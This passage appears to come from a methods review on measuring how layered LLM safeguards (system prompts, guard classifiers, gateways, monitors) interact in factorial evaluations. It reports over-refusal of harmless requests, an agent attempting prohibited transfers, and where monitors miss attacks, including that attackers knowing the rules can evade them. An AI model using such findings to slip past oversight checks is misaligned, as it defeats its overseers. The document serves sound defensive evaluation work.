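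Complementarity means that each safeguard needs the other, as when a prompt labels doubtful replies and a module withholds labelled ones. It can also make a system refuse harmless requests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested an open-weight model with seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests. When the safeguards ran one at a time, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one version of the system. With all seven running together, the system refused those 60 and another 23. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to two safeguards that change what the model generates, which changes the input to the other safeguards.

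Interference means that one safeguard weakens the other. For example, a prompt might tell the model to discuss dangerous subjects in neutral, clinical language. The model then refuses a few more requests, but a filter that looks for explicit vocabulary misses replies it used to block. In the table, the two safeguards together stop five attacks, one fewer than the filter stops alone.

An output filter can block only what the model lets through, so the number of blocks in its log depends on the order of the safeguards. In the last row, the module could stop six attacks, but its log shows only three blocks because the prompt had already stopped the other three. The order doesn't affect the total number of attacks stopped as long as neither safeguard changes the text the other receives. If an earlier safeguard rewrites that text, the pair may stop more or fewer attacks than their separate results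 suggest.

Redundancy and interference both give a positive interaction, so the four rates may not distinguish them. Records of individual attacks can. If each attack gives the same result every time, then, counting in attacks,

interaction = stopped by either safeguard alone + stopped by one alone but missed by the pair − stopped only by the pair.

The first term counts redundancy, the second interference, and the third complementarity. In the worked example, the prompt alone stops 20 of the 100 attacks, the module alone stops 30, and the two together stop 35. If the pair stops every attack that either safeguard stops alone, and no others, there must be exactly 15 attacks that both safeguards stop when used alone. When outputs vary at random, some attacks will change groups by chance, so the evaluator needs repeated runs to tell which changes are real.

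### The same rates on three scales

Whether two safeguards interact can depend on how the analyst expresses their effects. The attack success rates in the worked example were 40 per cent with neither safeguard, 20 with the prompt alone, 10 with the module alone and 5 with both. An analyst can compare these rates by subtracting them, dividing them or converting them to odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a rate of 20 per cent is equivalent to odds of 0.25.

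| Scale | Prompt's effect, module off | Prompt's effect, module on | Interaction | Predicted rate with both, if no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | −20 points | −5 points | +15 points | −10% |
| Ratio of rates | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | none (ratio of 1) | 5% |
| Odds ratio | × 0.375 | × 0.474 | ratio of about 1.26 | 4% |

If there were no interaction on the difference scale, the prompt would always remove 20 points and the module 30. Together they would lower the rate to −10 per cent, which is impossible, so the first three cells already guarantee an interaction on this scale. There is no interaction on the ratio scale, and a small one, a factor of 1.26, on the odds-ratio scale. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the logarithm of the odds, so its product term would be the logarithm of 1.26, or about +0.23.

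The ratio scale also gives a different answer if the analyst counts attacks stopped instead of attacks that succeed. The shares stopped in the four cells are 60, 80, 90 and 95 per cent. The prompt multiplies the share stopped by 1.33 with the module off but by only 1.06 with it on. Multiplying the separate effects of the prompt and the module gives a predicted share of 120 per cent for the pair. Odds ratios avoid this problem because swapping success and failure only inverts each ratio.

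Some interactions remain on every scale that keeps the rates in order. If a safeguard lowers the rate in one setting and leaves it unchanged or raises it in the other, no change of scale can make the two effects equal. This happens when both safeguards are necessary and when either is enough. In the worked example, each safeguard lowers the rate in both settings, so some change of scale can make its effects equal.

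### What the independence prediction assumes

The ratio scale matches the usual argument for stacking safeguards. In the worked example, the prompt lets through half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the module lets through a quarter. If attacks that get past the prompt are no more likely than others to get past the module, an eighth get past both, so the attack success rate falls from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. Multiplying the rates assumes that the safeguards fail independently and that neither changes how the other works.

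For two safeguards that see the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula:

joint failure = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of inputs that get past each safeguard, and ρ is the correlation between the two failures, which are independent when ρ is zero. With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.25, a correlation of 0.3 raises joint failure from 12.5 to 19 per cent, which would raise the attack success rate in the example from 5 to 7.6 per cent. The correlation cannot exceed about 0.58 with these values. At that limit, everything that gets past the module also gets past the prompt, so the pair blocks no more than the module alone.

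Yang tested the independence prediction on 560 agent actions that the system should have blocked. The rule layer missed 13.4 per cent and one judge missed 10.5 per cent, so the pair would miss 1.4 per cent if their misses were independent. The pair missed 1.3 per cent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent would together miss 1.1 per cent if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2 per cent. Yang also converted each pair's joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. Pairs of judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.6 layers, depending on the pair and the scoring rule, while the rule layer and a judge were equivalent to about 1.8 to 2.1.

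The result for the rule layer is encouraging, but the 1.3 per cent represents only seven failures. Yang writes that the data showed no correlation but that independence "was not established". Yang also discarded one of the planned tests for independence because it passed a pair of judges whose errors were plainly correlated. Even an independent safeguard can be weak, and the rule layer missed 53 per cent of the dangerous actions in cases that the rules were not written for. The study also did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write actions that none of them match.

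Safeguards that share no mechanism can still fail together because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose half of the attacks in a test set are crude and half are subtle. Each of two safeguards misses 10 per cent of the crude attacks and 50 per cent of the subtle ones, and they fail independently within each group. Each safeguard misses 30 per cent overall, so if their failures were also independent overall, 9 per cent of attacks would get past both. In fact 13 per cent do, which is the average of 1 per cent for crude attacks and 25 per cent for subtle ones. An evaluator who pools the two groups will therefore find an interaction on the ratio scale that does not exist within either group.

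Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of 100 harmful behaviours they could obtain. The average correlation between pairs of safeguards, excluding the strongest safeguard, was 0.585. It fell to 0.171 after they adjusted for how easily each behaviour could be obtained from the undefended model, so differences in difficulty between behaviours explained much of the correlation. Yang could not determine how much of the correlation between judges came from difficulty, because the estimate ranged from 32 to 62 per cent depending on the method.

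Random variation between attacks can also make the prediction look wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested four pairs of safeguards together and found that attacks obtained 66 to 76 per cent of the behaviours. They had predicted 59 to 67 per cent by counting the behaviours obtained from both safeguards in separate attacks. They conclude that such predictions overstate the protection that combined safeguards give. But their attacks involved a random search, and the results of two searches against the undefended model had a correlation of only 0.62. With that correlation and the undefended success rate of 74 per cent, the formula predicts that two searches would both obtain 67 per cent of the behaviours with no safeguard at all. The predictions for three of the four pairs were 65, 67 and 67 per cent, so randomness in the search could account for most of the gap for those pairs.

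### Choosing a scale

The difference scale suits questions about how much harm a safeguard prevents. If a system faces 10,000 attacks a month, the prompt prevents 2,000 successful attacks when used alone and 500 when the module is already in place. The prompt halves the success rate in both cases, but a developer weighing its benefits against its drawbacks needs to know how many successful attacks it prevents.

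The ratio of failure rates is the natural way to judge whether safeguards fail independently. If the joint failure rate is higher than the product of the individual rates, the second safeguard stops a smaller share of the attacks that get past the first than it stops of all attacks when used alone. Using both can still be worthwhile, since the second safeguard helps whenever it stops an attack the first one misses.

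Logistic regression keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 100 per cent, which is important when the model includes many test cases of varying difficulty. But practical questions can seldom be answered directly from its product term, so the analyst should convert the fitted model back into a rate for each cell. Otherwise a paper might report no significant interaction on the logistic scale even though the prompt's benefit falls from 20 percentage points to 5. Readers who have all four rates can calculate the interaction on whichever scale they need.

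### Floors and ceilings

One safeguard can hide another's effect by leaving nothing to improve, which is called a floor effect. If the module alone brings the attack success rate to zero, adding the prompt cannot lower it further. The prompt's measured effect is then zero however good the prompt is, and on the ratio scale it is zero divided by zero. The output filter that Deep and colleagues tested hid the effects of the other five defences in the same way.

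Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, including a guard model, a separate network trained to classify requests and replies. The guard model cut attack success from 74 to 3 per cent by itself, and all seven safeguards together cut it to 2 per cent. Because the guard model alone had brought the rate so close to zero, this comparison could not show whether the other six contributed anything. When Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model, attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time against the remaining six together and 65 per cent against the best of those six alone, so the weaker safeguards did contribute something.

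The choice of attack can also create a floor. One of the seven safeguards was a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. Plain harmful requests succeeded only 7 per cent of the time against the undefended model, and the filter left that figure unchanged. The filter lowered the success rate from 32 per cent to zero for requests with a string of machine-generated characters attached, but only from 74 to 72 per cent for fluent attacks written to look natural. An evaluator who tested only plain requests could have seen little benefit from any safeguard, because so few of those requests succeeded in the first place.

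A ceiling causes the same problem at the other end of the scale. On a second, harder set of harmless requests, a prompt that encouraged refusal led the model to refuse 86 per cent. The other six safeguards could add at most 14 percentage points to that, and with all seven in place the model refused 99.5 per cent.

When safeguards act in sequence, an early one may stop a test before it reaches a later one. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested simple imitation chat services with different defences. An unprotected service produced nine findings of leaked sensitive information, while a service with the full set of defences, including a scrubber designed to remove such information from replies, produced none. But a service without the scrubber also produced none, because its limit on requests per second cut off the multi-step test before the leak could occur. Maiorano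 did not test the scrubber alone, so the results do not show whether it works, which would matter if an attacker avoided the limit by sending the same requests slowly.

### Counting attempts as well as outcomes

An evaluator can often avoid a floor effect by measuring something that happens before the dominant safeguard acts. For a prompt combined with an output filter, this is the share of replies that are harmful before filtering. For an agent, it is the share of runs in which the agent attempts a prohibited action. The table shows a made-up case in which the module blocks every prohibited action and the prompt halves the number of attempts.

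| Cell | Runs with an attempt, % | Runs with a completed violation, % |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 |
| Prompt only | 20 | 20 |
| Module only | 40 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 0 |

For completed violations, the prompt's effect is −20 points with the module off and zero with it on, an interaction of +20. For attempts, the effect is −20 points in both settings, so there is no interaction. The completed-violations column shows that the prompt prevents no harm while the module works perfectly, and the attempts column shows that the prompt would halve the damage if the module failed.

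In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) distinguished attempted from completed violations in a simulated bank where transfers over $1,000 were prohibited. In one version, the software blocked prohibited transfers and the researchers counted attempts. In the other, the software let the transfers through and they counted completed violations. When Llama 3.1 had to do some arithmetic before the transfer, they report attempted violations in 82 per cent of cases and completed violations in 41 per cent. They conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the model's unsafe intentions.

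The design does not support that conclusion. The 41 per cent comes from the version without blocking, so blocking cannot be the reason it is lower. The paper also describes 50 runs per condition but gives 100 for this comparison, and 41 per cent of 50 is not a whole number. The figure most likely pools the 50 runs with blocking and the 50 without. Of the 100 runs, 82 would then contain a violation, and the 41 completed violations would all come from the version without blocking. Other rates in the paper's main table, such as 63 and 85 per cent, also require 100 runs. If this reading is right, the model broke the rule in 82 per cent of runs in each version, and the gap appears only because half of the runs had blocking switched on.

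The evaluator should record both attempts and completed violations in the same runs, in every cell. The evaluator should count runs with at least one attempt rather than total attempts, since an agent may try again after a block and inflate the total. The records should also keep each safeguard's own verdict, so that readers can choose how to count referrals to a human. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking or allowing them. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if those referrals counted as caught and 9.8 per cent if they did not.

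### The dispute over main effects

Statisticians disagree about whether a main effect is useful when the simple effects it averages differ. Critics object that the average may not describe any actual system. In the worked example, the prompt adds 12.5 points on average, but no system gains that amount. Neyman warned that interactions can go undetected, and Walwyn and colleagues describe his invented example, in which the simple effects were far from the main effects but the interaction was not statistically significant.

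The reply is that the average measures a treatment's effect across conditions that the experimenter has not fixed, rather than its effect in one setting. Yates pointed out that farming practice was rarely standardised, so there was often no single setting in which to measure the simple effect that Neyman wanted. He wrote in 1937 that an experimenter who tests one factor and guesses the levels of the others is "merely emulating the tactics of an ostrich". Later statisticians took the middle position that main effects are useful when the treatments in a trial reflect the range found in medical practice.

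Averaging a safeguard's effect over another factor is most justified when the developer cannot control that factor, such as the language a user writes in or the model a customer connects. A developer who chooses both the prompt and the filter needs the simple effect instead, which is the effect of one at the chosen setting of the other.

The average is most misleading when the simple effects have opposite signs. This happened in the smoking trial that Walwyn and colleagues reanalysed, where slightly more people quit after receiving either kind of text message alone, but far fewer quit after receiving both. In the interference example above, the prompt lowers the attack success rate by 30 points without the module and raises it by 10 points with it. A developer relying on the prompt's main effect of −10 points would add it to a system that has the module, and the attack success rate would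 rise. The module lowers the rate by 60 points without the prompt and by 20 points with it, so its main effect has the right sign in both cases.

A safeguard's effects can also cancel out completely when they have opposite signs. Suppose that each of two safeguards alone cuts the rate from 40 to 20 per cent, but with both on the rate is 40 per cent again. Both main effects are then zero. Walwyn and colleagues describe a screening method that considers interactions only if at least one main effect is large enough. A developer using this method would reject both safeguards, although either one alone would halve the rate. The research programme that used the method no longer recommends it and now compares the expected value of every combination. Two safeguards have only four combinations, so a developer can compare them directly, taking over-refusal and cost into account.

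## What counts as switching a safeguard off

Every effect in a 2×2 design is a difference between two levels of a factor, so it depends on the "off" level as much as the "on" level. The on level is usually easy to specify because it is the safeguard the developer plans to ship, but evaluators often leave the off level vague. "No system prompt" may mean an empty prompt, a default prompt from the model's vendor or some unrelated text. "No filter" may mean that the system allows everything the filter would have checked, blocks all of it, or passes it to a backup. Each option makes a different experiment, and in the BARBICAN gateway the choice among them changed the measured contribution of one component by a factor of 56.

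### Three baselines for a system prompt

An evaluator can compare a safety prompt with no prompt, the vendor's default prompt or a neutral prompt of equal length. The invented figures below extend the worked example by changing only this baseline. The attack success rate under the safety prompt stays at 20 per cent without the module and 5 per cent with it.

| Baseline for the prompt | Rate, module off, % | Rate, module on, % | Prompt's effect, module off | Prompt's effect, module on | Interaction |
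|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 40 | 10 | −20 | −5 | +15 |
| Vendor's default | 30 | 7 | −10 | −2 | +8 |
| Neutral, equal length | 34 | 8 | −14 | −3 | +11 |

With no prompt as the baseline, the 20-point fall combines the effects of the safety prompt's instructions, its length, and the presence of a system message. This is the right figure for a developer who would otherwise send no prompt. The second row measures the effect of replacing the default prompt, which is the relevant figure for a developer whose product already uses it. Comparing against the neutral prompt isolates the effect of the instructions' content. The neutral prompt, which is the same length, lowers the rate by 6 points, and the safety content lowers it by another 14. The interaction also changes from row to row, although the safety prompt and the module stay the same.

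A model can receive a system prompt even when the request omits one, because the chat template (the code that assembles messages into the text the model reads) may insert a default. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, the Qwen-2.5 models have a default that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". Qwen's documentation gives no default system message from Qwen3 onwards. If a team omits the system prompt for both generations, the "off" level therefore differs between them, since Qwen-2.5 still receives a system prompt and Qwen3 does not.

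A default can even contain safety wording. In a proposed change to Qwen's reasoning model QwQ, SumanthRH, in *Remove CoT prompt from chat template*, quotes a default that calls the model "a helpful and harmless assistant" and tells it to think step by step. A safety prompt that replaced this default would also remove the instruction to reason, and the comparison would mix the two changes. (Hugging Face lists QwQ among the models without the Qwen-2.5 default, so evaluators need to check the release they are using.)

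Published baselines labelled "neutral" are not always neutral in this sense. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tests agents that can call tools under three versions of a system prompt. The safety version adds 48 words telling the agent to verify that each action is authorised, and the neutral version adds nothing, so the measured effect of the safety version includes any effect of making the prompt longer. The shared base prompt also tells the agent to use the available tools, so the safety text works against an instruction in all three versions. This setup is realistic because deployed agents usually have such an instruction, but the result may not carry over to a prompt without it.

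### Building a neutral prompt

Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, shows how to build a length-matched baseline, although the text being tested gives advice on data analysis, not safety. The advice comes as a "skill", a reusable file of instructions and examples placed before the task. For the control, Huang wrote skills about setting up office supplies, using the same layout as the originals and staying within 1 per cent of their length.

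Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the pass rate was 68.3 per cent with no skill, 67.5 per cent with the data-science skill and 66.9 per cent with the office-supply skill. The difference of −0.8 points between the data-science skill and no skill is the sum of −1.4 points for adding irrelevant text and +0.6 points for making the text relevant, neither of which was statistically significant. Without the office-supply skill as a control, a small loss from the added length could have masked a small benefit from the content.

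Huang chose coherent text because random strings might distract the model in an unrealistic way. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random or other length-matched text, but for measuring how examples in a prompt change a model's internal activations. It argues that researchers can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of a longer prompt without such a control. Either kind of filler could still affect the model. Huang calls the office-supply text a control rather than a harmless placebo because unrelated instructions can change what a model does.

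Another option is to keep the text and scramble its content. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) defines a similar placebo for models that repair their own code, which keeps the surrounding structure but removes the relevant error information or assigns it to the wrong task. This is particularly useful when a model has always seen a certain kind of prompt in training. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulated user of a chatbot whose prompt lists personal facts and the conditions for revealing them. Every training example contained those conditions, so if an evaluator deleted them and performance fell, the cause could be the unfamiliar format rather than the missing information. The placebo therefore keeps the conditions but shuffles which facts they apply to.

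The same problem would arise with a model trained with its safety prompt always present. But scrambling gives the model wrong information instead of none. A scrambled safety prompt might contain instructions to refuse harmless requests and allow dangerous ones, and comparing the two prompts would then exaggerate the real one's benefit.

A single factorial design can also use different kinds of off level for different factors. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) breaks harmful requests into a topic, an operation and a detail that makes the request more specific, and runs all eight combinations to see which part determines whether an agent admits the request. Turning off the topic or the operation replaces it with a neutral phrase, but turning off the detail removes it entirely. The first two effects therefore compare harmful wording with neutral wording, while the third compares a phrase with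 its absence. Ranking all three by size has the same problem as ranking the prompt effects in different rows of the table above.

### Separating meaning from rewording

Even a perfectly matched neutral prompt differs from the safety prompt in more than its meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment. It changes the concept the experimenter is studying, but also the wording, grammar and number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). If different ways of expressing a concept such as "patient gender" produce different results, the effect of that concept is not uniquely defined.

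The paper's main example is a test of gender bias on 919 medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed it 14.1 per cent of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The first result therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is sensitive to gender.

Yang and colleagues propose comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. The shares should match because paraphrases that change more tokens have larger effects. When a Llama model was asked whether patients could manage their condition at home, a paraphrase that altered 5 per cent of the tokens changed 6 per cent of its answers, and one that altered 60 per cent changed 14 per cent. They also used a simpler baseline, an irrelevant sentence at the start of the prompt.

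They used the matched paraphrases to reanalyse a published benchmark that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style. Of 120 tests, only 5 remained significant, all for one style of writing on the smaller of two models. They also found that running the unchanged prompt repeatedly and measuring how much the answers varied would not have been enough. Of 24 comparisons, 14 exceeded that random variation, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

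The method can detect large effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87 per cent of one model's answers and 96 per cent of the other's. Its null results are weaker evidence. The benchmark had only 100 case descriptions, and a paraphrase may slightly alter the meaning, which would raise the baseline and make a real effect harder to find.

The lesson applies only partly to safety prompts. A flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it will be high for a model that reacts erratically to rewording. An attack success rate is less affected, because if rewording only changes which attacks succeed, the gains and losses roughly cancel. A 20-point fall is therefore unlikely to come from such changes alone. Part of it could still come from a one-way effect of added text, for example if the model refuses more often after any long, formal instruction,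 and the neutral prompt tests for this.

Evaluators need records of individual attacks to distinguish redundant safeguards from interfering ones, and reshuffling is a bigger problem for these records. If the safety prompt stops an attack on its own but not when combined with another safeguard, the difference may be due to a trivial change in the text. Evaluators can check for this by writing several versions of the safety prompt and testing whether the effect holds for all of them.

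### Off levels for a module

For a mitigation module there are also three main choices.

| Off level | What still runs | What the comparison with the working module measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nothing from the module | Its verdicts, delay, messages, and any routing or error rules that exist because of it |
| Constant verdict | The module, with its answer overwritten, for example by "allow" | The verdicts and whatever follows from them |
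| Sham | A stand-in that adds the same delay or text without judging the input | The judgement, apart from the side effects of having a module |

Replacing a check with one that always answers "allow" differs from replacing it with a sham when blocking an action produces text. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), checks on an agent's tool calls send the agent a message explaining each rejection, and the agent can then change its plan. The first replacement never sends that message. A sham could send similar messages at moments unrelated to any violation, which would show whether the agent behaves better because the check's rejections are correct or because interruptions make it more careful.

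A related design runs the check but doesn't act on the result. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) adds three functions in turn to an agent that performs actions such as cancelling reservations. In the first condition, no check runs. In the second, a verifier checks each action and records failures, but the action still goes ahead. In the third, the agent receives the verifier's objection and can revise the action up to twice, after which the last version goes ahead. The fourth condition blocks an action that still fails after these revisions. The second condition works like a constant "allow" that also logs what the verifier would have stopped.

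*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) used control messages to find which part of a module produces its effect. The monitor looks for tool results that arrive in the right format but make no sense, such as a negative price. It attaches a warning that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. With faults injected into the tool results, the monitor raised task completion from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent across four models.

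The warning helped because it included the list of tools. Without the list, it performed no better than no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. A detailed diagnosis from the monitor made no detectable difference compared with a general caution, and neither did changing when the warning appeared, although these tests could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. One control, which attached a warning to every tool result, had to be discounted because an audit after the run found that it also supplied the list.

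Shams can also fail by differing from the real thing in too many ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a planned comparison of real and sham attacks on an AI system. Every sham inserted a maintenance note of 202 characters. One family of real attacks used notes of 224 to 256 characters with different tags. The other families inserted no text and changed the system in other ways. The researchers could not fix this within their configuration and stopped the study before running any of its 680 planned episodes.

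### How BARBICAN handles a doubtful prompt

The most detailed evidence on removing modules comes from Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, whose research group built BARBICAN, a gateway between a language model and the external tools the model calls. They ran it on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. It blocked 80.7 per cent of the attacks and 4.2 per cent of the harmless prompts.

Early stages score each prompt, and prompts with an intermediate score go to an "arbitrator", a small neural classifier that labels them malicious or benign. Sending a stage only part of the traffic is called routing. The arbitrator received 7,453 prompts, of which 96.8 per cent were attacks.

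The arbitrator's verdict is not the final decision. A malicious verdict leads to a block. A benign verdict releases the prompt only if further rules permit it; otherwise the prompt stays unresolved, and the gateway blocks everything unresolved. This is a fail-closed default. (The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open, so an action goes ahead if the check itself crashes.)

The arbitrator can therefore influence only the prompts that a benign verdict would release, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş call the admissible set. The gateway blocks every other prompt that reaches the arbitrator, whatever label the arbitrator gives it. In normal operation, the arbitrator labelled 1,342 prompts benign. BARBICAN released 12 of them and blocked the other 1,330.

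### Deletion, substitution, repair and transplant

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş distinguish four operations that researchers report as ablation:

- Deletion switches the stage off, and its inputs go wherever the system then sends them.
- Substitution leaves the stage in place but overwrites its verdict with a constant.
- Repair corrects a fault in the stage.
- Transplant puts a different, independently validated classifier in the same position.

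Applied to the arbitrator, the operations changed very different numbers of decisions.

| Operation | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Deletion, with the stage's inputs marked as allowed | 674 |
| Deletion, with the inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Deletion, using the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Substitution, always "malicious" | 12 |
| Substitution, always "benign" | 140 |
| Repair of the arbitrator | 55 |
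| Transplant of a stronger classifier | 16 |

The first deletion lowered the share of attacks blocked from 80.7 to 75.3 per cent, but this is weaker evidence for the arbitrator than it appears. The deletion also moved all 7,453 prompts from "unresolved" to "allowed", so the fail-closed default no longer applied to them. A later stage blocked 6,767 of them again and the other 686 got through. The original system had released 12, so 674 decisions changed. When the prompts stayed unresolved instead, only 135 decisions changed. BARBICAN's own fallback treats an unavailable arbitrator as if it had answered "malicious", and under that rule the deletion changed 12 decisions.

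Substitution is less ambiguous because the routing and the release rules stay in place. With the verdict fixed at "malicious", the gateway blocked the 12 prompts that the arbitrator had released. All 12 were attacks, so the fixed verdict did better than the arbitrator. With the verdict fixed at "benign", the gateway released another 140 prompts, also all attacks. The admissible set, meaning the prompts whose release depended on the verdict, therefore had 152 members. Since all of them were attacks, no arbitrator in that position could have done better than one that always returned "malicious".

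Repair and transplant tests confirmed this. The arbitrator had been running with a setting meant for another model family, which garbled its input. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured its quality by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance. Correcting the setting raised the AUC from 0.39 to 0.86, but the gateway as a whole got slightly worse because the repaired arbitrator labelled more prompts benign, and the only prompts that a benign label could release were attacks.

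The transplant used Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier with an AUC of 0.92 on the prompts that reached the arbitrator. It correctly labelled 202 harmless prompts as benign, but BARBICAN blocked all of them anyway. When the same classifier was placed in the earlier stage that scores meaning, it changed 1,015 decisions, and the system blocked more attacks and fewer harmless prompts than the original. The weak result in the arbitrator's position was therefore not due to a weak classifier.

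### When deletion gives a fair answer

To find out when the two methods agree, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated a similar system from public classifiers, with Prompt Guard 2 as the router and Llama Guard 3 as the arbitrator. Attacks made up 48 per cent of the prompts that reached the arbitrator, and a benign verdict could release 2,009 of those prompts, including 1,231 harmless ones. In this system, the arbitrator did help, making 519 more correct decisions than the better of the two constant verdicts. Deleting it changed 2,253 or 1,288 decisions, depending on the definition of "off", and the two constant verdicts changed 1,288 and 721.

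They then changed which prompts reached the arbitrator. When at least 97 per cent of those prompts were attacks, no set of verdicts could have added more than 80 correct decisions per 3,000 prompts. The effect of deletion also depended on the release rule. Deletion with inputs allowed changed more than nine times as many decisions as substitution when a benign verdict could release only a tenth of the prompts, but fewer than substitution when it could release all of them. Deletion can therefore overstate or understate a stage's influence.

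Constant verdicts are also an easy way to test for a broken connection between a module and the final decision. In 42 versions of the simulated system, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş disabled the release rule so that benign verdicts had no effect. A check based on constant verdicts detected the fault in all 42 versions, while comparing overall accuracy before and after detected it in 20. Monitoring the arbitrator's AUC never detected it, because the classifier was unchanged.

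Deletion is still the right experiment for a developer who intends to remove a stage, provided that the inputs go where they would go after the real removal. The result can mislead readers who take it as a measure of how well the stage classifies its inputs. In the sample of 19 layered defences, only one paper stated what deletion did with a stage's inputs, and none substituted a constant.

The size of the effect in BARBICAN may be unusual. BARBICAN is one system, tested by the people who built it, and its release rules are so strict that they blocked nearly everything the arbitrator labelled benign. The rules had the same effect on a separate set of prompts, where attacks made up only 44 per cent of the prompts that reached the arbitrator. The transplanted classifier recognised 114 harmless prompts as harmless, and the gateway blocked all of them. Most of the 25,000 prompts came from the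 project's own generator, and the tests involved classifying prompts without running any agents.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş argue that the problem also affects systems other than BARBICAN. They cite an earlier gateway of their own and SafeHarness, an independent system in which a text-matching rule raises an alarm before a language model gives its verdict. The model cannot cancel the alarm, but it can still rewrite the text that reaches the agent. They examined only SafeHarness's code and routing rule, so nobody has yet applied all four operations to a complete system from another group.

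### Writing down the off level

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by settling the off level in writing before the first run.

1. Name the decision the result will inform, and describe what would run if the developer did not use the safeguard. If a product would otherwise run on the vendor's default prompt, that default is the off level.
2. For a prompt, save the full text that the model receives in each cell after the chat template has done its work. Check that text for default instructions about safety, reasoning or tools.
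3. For a module, state what happens to the inputs it would have judged: whether the system allows them, blocks them or sends them to a fallback. State which later stages still run, and whether a partial approval counts as a block. In BARBICAN, counting limited approvals as blocks removes nearly every effect of the arbitrator.
4. List what else disappears with the safeguard, such as delay, warning messages, extra attempts or routing rules. Decide for each item whether it is part of the safeguard or something to hold constant.
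5. If the question is why the safeguard works, add a neutral prompt, a constant verdict or a sham as an extra level. Inspect a few outputs first to confirm that the control matches the real safeguard in length, format and timing, and that it does not contain the active ingredient.
6. For a module that sees only part of the traffic, run it once with every verdict fixed at "allow" and once at "block". Report how many inputs reach it, how many are attacks, and how many harmless ones an "allow" verdict can release.
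7. Use the same off level for a safeguard in both cells where it is off, and label those cells by what runs in them, for example "filter returns allow" instead of "no filter".

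## Keeping everything else the same between conditions

The four cells should differ only in which safeguards are on, but in practice they often differ in other ways. The guarded system may reply in a structured format while the unguarded one writes free text, or the team may reuse a baseline that it ran months earlier on an older version of the model. The sampling settings, the number of turns, the judge and the parser (the code that extracts an answer from a reply) can also change from cell to cell. The evaluator can still subtract scores between cells to estimate a main effect for each safeguard and an interaction, but those estimates then include the effects of the other differences.

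Small differences in how an evaluation is run can change its results. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 post by the researcher David Gringras, describes a joint exercise in late 2024 by the American and British AI safety institutes and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre. All three ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to differences in how they parsed the outputs and how long they let the replies run.

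The errors that an unintended difference causes in a 2×2 design depend on which cells it affects. Suppose it raises the measured attack success rate by 4 points in each cell it affects. The table shows the resulting errors, in percentage points.

| Cells affected | Error in the prompt's main effect | Error in the module's main effect | Error in the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cells with the prompt | +4 | 0 | 0 |
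| Both cells with the module | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Only the cell with both safeguards | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Only the cell with neither | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If something else changes whenever one safeguard is turned on, its effect looks like part of the safeguard's effect, and the four rates alone can't separate the two. Any difference introduced by reusing a baseline affects only the cell with neither safeguard, so it distorts both main effects and can create an interaction where none exists.

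### The hotel-marketplace audit

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, audited one of their own promising results and found that much of it came from a difference of this kind. They had built a simulated marketplace in which one AI agent sells hotel stays to another. Each buyer has a hidden profile that sets how much the buyer values breakfast, a quiet room or late checkout, and how good the alternative to buying is. The seller asks questions for two rounds and then makes an offer.

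The marketplace can impose two rules on sellers. The information rule blocks questions and answers about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives. The conduct rule limits the compulsory part of the package to essentials and makes everything else optional. Zhu and Chang scored each deal by its welfare, meaning the package's value to the buyer minus both the seller's cost and the value of the buyer's alternative. The price cancels out because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. A failed deal scores zero.

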